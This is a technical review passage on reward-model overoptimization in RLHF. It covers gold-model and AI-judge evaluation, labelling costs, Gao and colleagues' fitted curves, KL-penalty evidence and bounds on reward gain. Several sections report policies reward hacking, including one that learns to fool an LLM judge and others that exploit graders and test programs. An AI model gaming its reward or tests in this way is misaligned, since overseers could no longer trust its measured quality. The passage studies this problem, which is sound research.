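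Recent work also relies on gold reward models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses one to decide win rates. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tracks gold reward against KL to compare its method with an ordinary KL penalty. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) scores policies on 2,000 instructions every 300 training steps. Human labels on that scale would cost $600 per checkpoint at the rate Dubois and colleagues paid, $300 per 1,000 judgments. It is unclear how many groups have drawn human-judged curves for models from 2025 or 2026.

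The gold model is also a reward model, so it can misjudge the unusual text that a policy writes at high KL. If both the gold model and the proxy overrate long answers, gold reward will keep rising after people stop preferring longer answers. The gold model could also underrate unfamiliar answers that people would like, so that gold reward falls too early, and the gold curve alone can't show which error has occurred.

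Clean labels may cause a more systematic difference. A gold model that always prefers the response it scores higher is more consistent than any group of people. Dubois and colleagues tested the effect of consistency by training reward models on AI-generated labels. With labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, or from a varied pool of 13 AI annotators, the win rate of best-of-n kept rising as n grew. When they flipped 25% of the labels at random, the win rate rose and then fell. A gold-model study without added label noise may therefore put the peak at a higher KL than a study with human labels would, because its proxy was trained on more consistent labels than people provide.

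Comparing average proxy and gold rewards can also miss disagreements among the highest-scoring responses, which optimization favors most. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* notes this problem and instead rescales the two sets of rewards and compares their whole distributions. This reveals mismatches that averages hide, but it still compares the proxy with a gold model rather than with human judgments.

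### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that reads two responses and picks the better one. Like a human judge but unlike a typical reward model, it can follow written instructions about what to look for. It is also cheap. Dubois and colleagues used a pool of 13 AI judges, which ran on GPT-4, ChatGPT and Davinci003 and cost $12 per 1,000 judgments. These judges agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as a fourth person did (66%). Across eleven systems, the rankings from the simulated and human pipelines had a correlation of 0.98.

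The win rates themselves were much less accurate than the ranking. The pool gave GPT-4 a win rate of 79%, while people gave it 70%. For the fine-tuned LLaMA model, the pool's figure was 37% and people's was 44%. These errors of seven to nine points ran in opposite directions, and the whole human-judged gain from PPO in that study was eleven points. A constant error would shift a true-quality curve up or down without moving its peak, but an error that changes with the policy would alter the curve's shape.

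Dubois and colleagues found a clear case of the second kind. They used PPO to train policies on noisy labels from the AI pool. When the pool judged the results, PPO raised the win rate from 37% to 47%. When people judged them, the best of these policies had a win rate of 43%, slightly below the 44% of the model it started from. The proxy had learned the preferences of the same AI annotators who later judged the policies, so a policy could score well by satisfying preferences that people did not share.

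The same problem can hide overoptimization completely. When Dubois and colleagues used a single GPT-4 prompt for both the training labels and the final evaluations, they saw no fall in measured quality. Best-of-1,024 also looked much better than PPO, contrary to the human results. The prompt agreed with individual human judgments about as well as people agreed with each other, so an ordinary validation of the judge would not have revealed the problem. However, the experiment changed the labels and the judge together. The label-flipping test suggests that much of the effect came from training on unusually consistent labels, and a GPT-4 judge might still detect a fall in the quality of a policy trained on human labels.

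The pool of AI judges preferred the longer answer 64% of the time and answers with lists 63% of the time, close to the human figures. This makes the pool useful for predicting what annotators will choose, but it can't show whether longer answers are better, because it repeats the annotators' bias. The simulated annotators also often preferred whichever answer came first, so Dubois and colleagues randomized the order.

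All these figures are for 2023 models, and current judges are much more capable. A better judge should catch more factual errors than a crowdworker would. But even with a more capable model, it is still risky to use the same one for both the training labels and the evaluations, as studies of AI feedback might do. It is safer to take them from different sources. The research on DPO also uses GPT-4 win rates as its main measure of quality, but its preference data came from other sources.

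### Agreement along the curve

Validation studies usually report a judge's average agreement with people on responses from ordinary models. A judge used to estimate a true-quality curve must also agree with people on responses from policies far from the reference. Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement separately for three policies, using pairs of summaries from the same policy. Each figure is the percentage of pairs on which the judge chose the same summary as a labeler.

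| Judge | 1.3B supervised | 6.7B supervised | 6.7B after PPO (14 nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 69 | 71 | 60 |
| 6.7B reward model | 71 | 70 | 62 |
| 1.3B reward model | 66 | 68 | 57 |
| ROUGE | 58 | 57 | 50 |
| Always choosing the longer summary | 54 | 57 | 56 |

The larger reward model, which the PPO policy had optimized, lost about seven points of agreement with labelers on summaries from the tuned policy. Overoptimization could explain the drop, but summaries from a tuned policy may also be more alike and so harder to tell apart. Labelers also agreed less with each other, though that figure has a standard error of six points. ROUGE's agreement with labelers fell to chance. Bai and colleagues saw a similar decline in a preference model trained on all their data. Its accuracy was 74% on responses from their initial models, 70% on best-of-n responses and 67% on responses from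 models trained with reinforcement learning.

Lower agreement does not by itself distort the curve. Suppose a judge reverses a quarter of its verdicts at random. A policy with a true win rate of 60% then scores 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%, and one with a true win rate of 50% still scores 50%. Every difference shrinks by half, but the peak stays at the same KL. The experimenter needs four times as many judgments to detect the peak, which is practical with an AI judge.

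Directional errors are worse. If tuning makes answers longer and the judge favors longer answers more than people do, its error grows with KL, and quality will appear to peak too late or not at all. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model had this kind of error. When people improved a summary by making it longer, the model preferred the new version 89% of the time, the same as human evaluators, but when they improved it by making it shorter, the model preferred it only 66% of the time, against 76% for the evaluators.

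An experimenter can check for this by collecting human labels at low, middle and high KL and comparing the judge's win rate with the human win rate at each level. If the gap is steady, the judge's curve probably has the right shape. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* measures every 50 steps how often a proxy and a gold reward model agree on the current policy's responses. A similar check with people would take far fewer labels than having them judge every checkpoint, but more than most validation studies collect.

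### How many judgments a curve needs

Suppose two policies have win rates near 50% against a common baseline, and an experimenter wants to know whether they differ by δ. The usual standard accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real difference. The number of judgments needed for each policy is

n = 2 · p(1 − p) · (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²,

where p is the win rate, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for those two error rates. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.02, this gives about 9,800. The costs below use Dubois and colleagues' price of $300 per 1,000 human judgments.

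| Difference in win rate | Judgments per policy | Cost per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | $120 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | $470 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | $2,900 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | $11,800 |

With 805 judgments per policy, as in Dubois and colleagues' evaluations, an experimenter can reliably detect differences of about seven percentage points or more. That was enough to establish the gain from 44% to 55%, but a three-point decline after the peak would usually have gone unnoticed.

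Comparing two methods means judging several policies from each. Judging eight checkpoints per method at two-point precision would take about 157,000 comparisons, more than twice as many as Stiennon and colleagues released in their dataset, and would cost $47,000. That price is for crowdworkers judging short answers to simple instructions, and experts checking long technical answers would cost far more.

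Deciding which of two checkpoints is better takes fewer human judgments if people compare them directly instead of comparing each with a common baseline. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a policy that wins 51% of comparisons against the baseline would beat one that wins 49% about 52% of the time. Telling 52% from 50% takes about 4,900 judgments in total, instead of 9,800 for each policy. Fitting a smooth curve through all the checkpoints also helps by pooling their labels, provided the true curve has roughly the assumed shape.

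Asking more people to judge the same responses adds much less information than collecting judgments on new prompts and newly sampled responses. To get close to 9,800 judgments from 805 instructions, an experimenter could have 12 people judge each pair of answers. But if two people agree on 70% of pairs, their votes have a correlation of 0.4, and the 9,660 judgments carry about as much information as 1,800 independent ones.

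Finding the KL at which quality peaks is harder than showing that quality eventually falls, because the curve is nearly flat around its peak and policies several nats apart may differ by less than a point. Experimenters with a modest budget for human labels can learn more by collecting most of them well before and well after the suspected peak, where the differences are larger, and using a gold model or an AI judge for the middle.

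## The rise and fall of true quality under best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Because a gold reward model can score any number of responses, experimenters can fit an equation to the true-quality curve. Gao and colleagues did this in 2022 for best-of-n and PPO, and several later studies copy their design.

### The gold-model experiment

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project for training GPT-3 to follow written instructions. The policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, which Gao and colleagues first fine-tuned on human demonstrations. It generated 100,000 pairs of responses, each pair to the same prompt, and the response with the higher gold score was labeled as preferred. The researchers set aside 10% of these comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They excluded two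 smaller proxies that did little better than chance.

They then optimized against each proxy with best-of-n and PPO, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. They rescaled the gold scores to a variance of one, so a gold reward of 0.5 is a gain of half a standard deviation over the untuned policy.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 selected "A sponge", which the proxy scored 0.23 and the gold model 0.48. Best-of-100 selected an answer about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. At n = 30,000, the selected answer was a pothole, which the proxy scored 0.95 and the gold model 0.55. The gold model makes mistakes too, since it scored the pothole above the sponge. Rewards on single prompts are this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many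 prompts.

### Two fitted curves

Write d for √KL. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold reward well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

In both formulas, α controls how steeply true quality rises and β controls how much the curve bends. Both coefficients vary by method and by proxy, and α means something different in each formula. For small d, the best-of-n formula rises in proportion to √KL, as does the theoretical limit on the improvement possible within a KL budget.

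Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, which is about 6 nats, and only then ran best-of-60,000, which reaches 10 nats. The new results matched the formula's prediction. This was a genuine extrapolation but a short one, from 2.4 to 3.2 on the √KL axis. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the low-KL part of each curve and checked the fit against the rest, which is a weaker test because they had already seen the high-KL data when they chose the formula.

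Neither formula was derived from theory. The one for reinforcement learning must be wrong near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but the resulting formula extrapolated much worse. A power law, d(α − βd^γ), also has a finite slope but needs an extra coefficient, and the best fits had a γ so small that the curve was nearly logarithmic. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues later applied the logarithmic form to DPO and related methods.

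The proxy reward was harder to model than the gold reward. A straight-line fit predicted it poorly, even though its curve was nearly straight when plotted against √KL, and Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula.

### Where the peaks are

The peak of each curve is where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope of αd − βd² is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/2β, where the gold reward is α²/4β.

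The gold reward is back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of αd − βd log d is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is βd.

It returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e times the distance and about 7.4 times the KL.

With α = 0.60 and β = 0.12 for best-of-n, values invented for easy arithmetic, gold reward peaks at d = 0.60/0.24 = 2.5, a KL of 6.25 nats, where it is 0.36/0.48 = 0.75. With α = 0.33 and β = 0.11 for reinforcement learning, α/β is 3, so gold reward peaks at d = e² ≈ 7.39, a KL of about 55 nats, where it is 0.11 × 7.39 ≈ 0.81.

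| KL (nats) | n needed for best-of-n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 147 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 6.25 | 1,400 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 25 | 200 billion | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 55 | Out of reach | | 0.81 |
| 100 | Out of reach | | 0.77 |
| 403 | Out of reach | | 0.00 |

The best-of-n curve bends more sharply, but in this example true quality could not fall far in practice because that would take too many samples. With 60,000 samples per prompt, only 7% of the peak gain is lost, and losing all of it would take 200 billion. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since a developer can reach a KL divergence of hundreds of nats just by training for longer.

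### What α and β might mean

If the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and noise are both normally distributed, then selecting responses for a high proxy reward selects for quality and positive noise in proportion to their variances. If the noise has half the variance of the gold reward, for example, the gold reward rises two thirds as fast as the proxy reward. With any amount of noise, the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward but never falls as selection gets stronger.

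Noise of this kind therefore cannot explain the peak. Gao and colleagues suggest that the noise accounts for the difference between the proxy's slope and α. They attribute the β term mostly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, where the proxy is wrong in a consistent direction. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They did not test this interpretation of the fit separately.

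They also use the formula to predict the benefit of collecting fresh labels and training a new reward model several times during a run. With k rounds that each cover a distance of d/k, the formula gives

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k),

a gain of βd log k over a single round. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. For a fixed total distance, the predicted gain grows without limit as the rounds get shorter, because the formula's slope is infinite at zero. Gao and colleagues accept that the prediction must fail beyond some number of rounds, and they didn't run the experiment.

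### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Larger proxies gave better results. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy, and β fell as the proxy grew.

Under the reinforcement learning formula, a small fall in β shifts the peak substantially, because the peak depends on β exponentially. In the invented example, reducing β by 10% moves the peak from 55 nats to 106 and raises its height from 0.81 to 1.02. The same reduction in the best-of-n example moves the peak only from 6.25 nats to 7.7. The KL at the reinforcement learning peak is also hard to predict, since a small error in the fitted β produces a large error in the predicted KL.

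More preference data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though the coefficients did not follow a clear pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, the larger ones generally faster. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold reward as one pass, while one pass over 8,000 gave a substantially higher one. Aouad and colleagues have since found that the peak gold reward grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

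Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. They had expected it to exploit the proxy sooner, but gold reward peaked for both policies at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a different pattern in some runs. They trained Qwen3 models to write stories with online DPO, which repeatedly samples pairs of responses from the current policy and trains on a judge model's choice between them. A larger language model served as the gold judge. When the training judge reasoned before each verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold rating peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy's around step 320, while the two smallest policies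 were still near their peaks when training ended around step 460. When the training judge answered directly, larger policies reached higher gold ratings. The peaks are measured in training steps, and a larger policy might cover more KL per step, so they don't contradict Gao and colleagues' result. But they suggest that the earlier study's two policy sizes and one kind of reward model were too few to settle how policy size affects overoptimization.

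### KL or proxy reward on the horizontal axis

Reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n both to improve the gold reward and to damage it. In *Lecture 9* of his course, Lambert puts the difference at about ten times. Gao and colleagues attribute it to how each method searches. Best-of-n only picks among responses that the reference policy already writes, so its KL grows slowly. PPO updates the policy repeatedly, each time starting from the last version, so the changes accumulate.

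PPO's extra KL must come from the way it trains, because the KL-penalized objective does not require it. The objective's exact solution, the exponential tilt, achieves at least as much proxy reward as best-of-n at the same KL.

Aouad and colleagues ran a version of this ideal case. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts, scored them with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and reweighted them by the tilt formula instead of training a policy. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. The peak gold reward depended on the amount of preference data in nearly the same way for the tilt as for best-of-n. The reweighting cannot produce a KL divergence above log 8,192, or about 9 nats, so the results don't cover the range where most of PPO's optimization happens.

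Best-of-n and PPO look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL. PPO at first needs slightly more proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward then peaks higher. This fits Stiennon and colleagues' remark that labelers rated best-of-n and PPO policies similarly when their proxy rewards matched. Proxy reward is therefore a better scale than KL for comparing how hard two methods have optimized, though it is imperfect because the two peaks still differ in height.

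The methods therefore produced different curves on either axis. A developer with enough computing power to train past the early stage could reach a higher gold reward with PPO than with best-of-n, but PPO would use many more nats of KL divergence.

### Does a stronger KL penalty move the curve?

If training always found the exact optimum, changing the penalty strength λ could only move a policy along the single curve of exponential tilts. But a real run can reach a KL divergence of 20 nats either by converging there under a penalty or by being stopped there before it converges, and the resulting policies may differ.

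Gao and colleagues compared a KL penalty with early stopping, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the run level off at a lower KL, but the gold reward at any given KL was the same as without the penalty, so for gold reward the penalty was equivalent to early stopping. Penalized runs earned more proxy reward at the same KL with no gain in gold reward, which widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues therefore left the penalty out of their other runs.

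*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of the risks of language models, draws the natural conclusion that the penalized runs had learned a different policy from the unpenalized runs, and that the two happened to get the same gold-model score. The first author of the paper that reported the runs, who uses the forum name leogao, was asked about this when he posted the results online. He guessed that penalized runs take many more steps to reach the same KL, and that the extra steps "do something weird". He had no data on how different the two policies were.

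Whether early stopping is equivalent to a KL penalty depends on the optimizer. Suppose every training step multiplied each response's probability by exp(ηr), where r is its proxy reward and η a small step size, and then rescaled the probabilities to add up to one. After t steps, the policy would be an exponential tilt of the initial policy with 1/λ = ηt. Stopping an unpenalized run early would then give the same policy as training to convergence with some KL penalty, so the proxy and gold rewards would also be the same.

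Ordinary gradient ascent takes another route. It changes a response's score in proportion to how often the policy already gives that response, so rare responses gain slowly. In the earlier example with plain, good and flashy responses, compare the two at 0.21 nats:

| Route to 0.21 nats | Flashy responses | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent without a penalty, stopped early | 2% | 0.35 | 0.30 |
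| Exact optimum under a penalty | 8% | 0.40 | 0.14 |

Here the penalty raises proxy reward slightly but halves the true value, because the rare response it promotes is bad. If that response had been as good as its proxy score, the penalized policy would have been better on both measures. Whether a penalty helps at a given KL therefore depends on how good the rare responses with high proxy scores are, and on how quickly the optimizer finds them. The equal gold rewards in Gao and colleagues' sweep look more like a coincidence of their setup than a law.

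They mostly used default PPO settings and warned that this result in particular could be sensitive to those settings. leogao added that other settings had not always produced the same behavior, although he had also seen it in other environments. He said he was less confident in this result than in the paper's others. The claim that the curves match is based on their overlap in a plot.

Lambert's textbook states the opposite, that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL, though the run may need more steps to reach that KL. The September 2026 edition (Lambert) keeps the sentence but offers no experiment to support it. If overoptimization means the gap between proxy and gold reward, Gao and colleagues measured the reverse. The claim could still be true with other training settings, as their warning allows.

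### Later experiments with the penalty

The rise and fall has replicated well. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reproduced it with open models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found the same pattern under PPO with OPT models.

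Evidence on the penalty is more mixed. Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement, then trained PPO policies at several penalty strengths. With a single reward model, they needed λ = 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, which significantly reduced the policy's final gold reward. Stopping a run well before the peak also reduces final gold reward, so this result is compatible with Gao and colleagues' account, and it provides no evidence that a strong penalty improves the curve.

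Changing the reward worked better than relying on a KL penalty alone. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, then either penalized responses on which the models disagreed or used only the lowest of the five scores. With either method, a small KL penalty (λ = 0.01) was enough to prevent overoptimization without notably reducing performance.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) offers stronger evidence for the KL penalty, comparing it with a bonus for varied output that does not depend on the original model. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, training with the penalty remained stable, while training with the bonus overoptimized. However, the penalized models also stayed closer to the original, so the penalty may have helped by limiting how far they moved rather than by improving true quality at a given KL. Among the runs with the bonus,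 a 2.8-billion-parameter model had badly overoptimized at a KL where the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models had not yet collapsed, so a KL that is safe for one model may be too high for another in the same family.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the KL penalty for PPO and for a new algorithm, and found almost the same relation between KL and the reward model's score for both. Gao and colleagues' sweep shows that gold reward can behave differently from this proxy reward, so the result is only weak evidence that the two algorithms also have a similar relation between KL and gold reward.

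Raychev and colleagues tried five penalty strengths in online DPO, from 0.1 down to 0.002. The weakest penalty gave the highest gold rating, peaking at 1,122 points on their Elo scale, compared with 357 for the strongest. The logged KL at those peaks was about 0.89 and 0.06, respectively. These runs probably never got far enough for a strong penalty to be useful, and a weaker one let the policy improve further. The researchers smoothed the KL values before storing them and warn against reading a precise curve from them.

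The most direct evidence on whether the KL penalty λ changes the curve of gold reward against KL is still a single 2022 sweep, which used one policy size and one proxy size. It supports treating the penalty as a way to choose where on the curve to stop. A convincing test would compare gold rewards at equal KL across several penalties, learning rates and random seeds. Until someone runs that test, developers have little reason to expect that raising λ will improve peak gold reward, and some reason to expect that it will raise proxy reward at the same KL.

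### The penalty in 2025 and 2026

Whether developers use a KL penalty now depends largely on where the reward comes from. Most still use one when the reward comes from a learned reward model, and Lambert calls it the main practical way to limit overoptimization. The penalty can do this without improving the curve of true quality against KL, because a policy that stays near the reference never reaches the part where quality falls steeply. The open training library open-instruct fixes the penalty coefficient λ at 0.05.

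Many developers leave out the KL penalty when a rule checks the answer, as in mathematics or coding. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty may not improve performance, and partly to its slowing of training. Their examples include GLM-4.5 and Olmo. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 also removed the penalty to speed up improvement. He and his colleagues tested a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. It made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so their final recipe sets the penalty's weight, λ, to zero.

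Agents have made another distance important, the one between the policy in training and the copy that generates the text. An agent may take more than 20 turns to finish a task, and by then the policy in training has often changed, which can make training unstable. In TMax, this instability was absent below 5 turns and grew beyond 10. Several 2026 recipes therefore ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two copies. Like PPO's band, this filter does not limit the total distance from the reference policy.

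PPO's clipping band may reduce overoptimization more than its purpose suggests. Gao and colleagues noticed that it slowed the growth of KL from the reference and seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, but they did not know why. Nobody seems to have established whether the newer limits have the same side effect.

Ackermann and colleagues propose another replacement for the KL penalty. They argue that a proxy's errors often form narrow peaks, where a slight change in the response changes the score a lot, so they train the policy to avoid regions where the reward is that sensitive. In their experiments this beat a KL penalty, including on GPT-judged win rates in RLHF. They also found that periodically resetting the reference policy to the current one improved results on summarization. Both findings suggest that the type of restraint matters more than its strength,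 though a method with a higher final score isn't necessarily better at equal KL.

Dropping the penalty is riskier when the checker is itself a language model. In one of Ackermann and colleagues' runs, a small Qwen model was trained on grade-school mathematics with rewards from a larger Qwen judge that had access to the correct answers. The policy still learned to fool the judge, and its real accuracy collapsed. Rule-based checkers are harder to fool, but Lambert notes that models trained on coding and agent tasks now exploit graders and test programs too.

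## How much reward a given KL budget can buy

If the reward model were perfect, there would be no overoptimization, because the score a policy optimizes would be its true quality. A KL budget would still limit how much the policy could improve. The limit depends on how much reward varies across the reference policy's responses, because tuning can only shift probability among responses that the reference policy already gives.

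### The square-root bound

The derivation of the exponential tilt already contains most of the proof. It showed that no policy can score higher than λ log Z on the penalized objective. Write r̄ for the reference policy's average reward and E₀ for an average over its responses. Subtracting r̄ from both sides gives, for any policy with a KL of K nats and any positive λ,

gain ≤ λK + λ log E₀[exp((r − r̄)/λ)].

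The last term grows with the spread of the rewards. A reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if

log E₀[exp(t(r − r̄))] ≤ σ²t²/2 for every t,

which roughly means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Setting t = 1/λ turns the first inequality into

gain ≤ λK + σ²/(2λ).

This holds for every λ, so it holds for the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is σ/√(2K). Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), and the result is

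gain ≤ σ√(2K).

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses this argument to explain why reward gains in earlier experiments grew roughly with √KL. The gain is at most 1.41σ at 1 nat, 2.83σ at 4 nats and 4.47σ at 10 nats, so doubling the maximum gain takes four times the KL. This limit applies to every training algorithm, and raising it at a given KL requires a reference policy with a wider spread of rewards.

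The bound applies to any sub-Gaussian quantity, including true quality, because the proof does not depend on the policy having been trained on r. It limits losses as well as gains. For example, a policy 2 nats from its reference cannot be more than 2σ better or worse than the reference on average.

The parameter σ can be much larger than the standard deviation. Suppose a checker gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, and the reference policy is correct 1% of the time. The standard deviation is 0.10. A policy that is always correct has a KL of 4.6 nats and gains 0.99. Using 0.10 for σ would put the ceiling at only 0.30. The smallest σ that satisfies the definition is 0.33, which puts the ceiling at 0.99.

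Rewards with a fixed range are sub-Gaussian, with σ at most half the range. But most reward models end in a linear layer, so their scores have no built-in range. For a class of heavier-tailed rewards called sub-gamma, Mroueh's bound has a second term, cK, where c measures how heavy the tail is. The gain in reward can then grow almost in proportion to KL.

### The exact gain

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replaced the bound with an equation that needs no assumption about tails. For the exponential tilt π_λ, the log ratio of tuned to reference probability is r/λ − log Z. Averaging it over the tilt's responses, and then over the reference policy's responses, gives

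KL(π_λ ‖ π₀) = E_λ[r]/λ − log Z

−KL(π₀ ‖ π_λ) = E₀[r]/λ − log Z.

Subtracting the second line from the first removes log Z and leaves

gain = λ · [KL(π_λ ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π_λ)].

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. In the three-response example with 1/λ = 1.2, the two KL divergences are 0.207 and 0.137 nats. Their sum divided by 1.2 is 0.287, which matches the rise in proxy reward from 0.110 to 0.397.

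Along the proxy frontier, a small increase in the KL budget adds λ units of reward per nat, and λ falls as the budget grows. The first term, λ · KL(π_λ ‖ π₀), is the reward the policy would have gained if every nat had added only as much as the last one. The second term is the extra reward gained because earlier nats added more.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also rewrote the gain so that it can be calculated before any training. Let w = exp(r/λ)/E₀[exp(r/λ)], which is the tilt's density ratio for each response. The average of any quantity q under the tilt is E₀[q · w]. Since w averages one, the change in q is

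E_λ[q] − E₀[q] = Cov₀(q, w),

a covariance over the reference policy's responses. Setting q = r gives the reward gain.

### When the square-root law is exact

Suppose the reference policy's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The tilt moves the distribution up by σ²/λ without changing its width. The KL is σ²/(2λ²) in both directions, so the Jeffreys formula gives a gain of λ · σ²/λ² = σ²/λ. The square-root bound gives the same value, σ · √(σ²/λ²) = σ²/λ.

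When rewards are normal, a tilt achieves the earlier square-root bound exactly. For small budgets, the square-root law also holds approximately for any reward without extremely heavy tails, with the standard deviation in place of σ. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the law can fail at larger budgets, but they overstate this result when they write that it disproves the square-root scaling and that the bound cannot be achieved.

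The table gives the largest possible gain for three reward distributions, each with a standard deviation of 1. The first has a maximum reward and an exponential tail below it. The third is the mirror image of the first, with a minimum and an exponential tail above it.

| KL (nats) | Tail below a maximum | Normal | Tail above a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 1.41 | 2.15 |
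| 3 | 0.98 | 2.45 | 4.75 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 4.47 | 12.61 |

At 0.1 nats, the three policies have fairly similar rewards. The first runs out of better responses well before 10 nats, while the third is still gaining slightly more than one unit of reward per nat at that point.

### How close best-of-n comes

Best-of-n doesn't use the tilt formula, so it generally falls short of the limit. For normal rewards, the best of 16 draws averages 1.77σ above the mean. Its KL is 1.84 nats by the standard formula, and the limit at that KL is 1.92σ. Best-of-16 therefore achieves 92% of the possible gain, compared with 91% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 1,000.

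Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that a policy with nearly the best reward for its KL must be close to the tilt. If the policy's KL is no larger than the tilt's and its reward is lower by ε, the KL from the policy to the tilt is at most ε/λ. For best-of-16 with normal rewards, the KL to the tilt is 0.29 nats.

The shape of the reward distribution matters a great deal here too. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, proved that, for continuous rewards, best-of-n equals the tilt exactly only when rewards have a maximum and an exponential tail below it. This is the first distribution in the table above. On its mirror image, best-of-n does much worse:

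| Rewards under the reference policy | Gain of best-of-16 | Limit at the same KL | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tail below a maximum | 0.94 | 0.94 | 100% |
| Normal | 1.77 | 1.92 | 92% |
| Exponential tail above a minimum | 2.38 | 3.29 | 72% |

When rare responses have enormous rewards, the best policy makes them far more likely. Best-of-n can multiply a response's probability by at most n, so it misses much of the possible gain in reward.

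Yang and colleagues showed that best-of-n and the tilt become equivalent as responses get longer, assuming that the model draws each token independently, the reward adds up token by token, and n grows as the exponential of the KL budget. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended this to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. They proved that the KL between the two policies, divided by the response length, goes to zero. The total KL could still grow, but only more slowly than the length. Mroueh gives a bound for finite n and bounded rewards, but it grows exponentially with 1/λ, so it may be uninformative under strong optimization.

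Best-of-n looks even better when researchers measure win rate, the chance that a tuned response has a higher reward than a reference response. Win rate depends only on how responses rank, so a few enormous rewards make no difference. Beirami and colleagues showed that the win rate of best-of-n is at most n/(n + 1), which is 94.12% for n = 16. When rewards are continuous, best-of-n reaches this bound, and the best possible win rate at the same KL is 94.13%. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that, among methods that only sample from the reference policy and score the samples, best-of-n is suboptimal for expected reward but optimal for win rate, up to a logarithmic factor.

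### Estimating the limit for a real model

Because the covariance formula uses only the reference policy, an experimenter can estimate the frontier without training anything. The steps for one prompt are:

1. Sample many responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Choose a λ and give each response a weight proportional to exp(r/λ), with the weights adding up to one.
3. Subtract the plain average reward from the weighted average to get the gain.
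4. Divide the weighted average reward by λ and subtract the log of the average of exp(r/λ) to get the KL.

Averaging over prompts gives one point on the frontier, and repeating the calculation for other values of λ gives the rest. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) uses the same weights to generate text. It picks one of n draws with probability proportional to its weight, instead of always taking the best.

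Monteiro Paes and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses per prompt and varied λ from 0.01 to 10. The frontier estimated from 1,000 responses was nearly the same as the one from 10,000 over most of the KL range, while 10 or 100 responses gave a frontier that was too low and ended too early.

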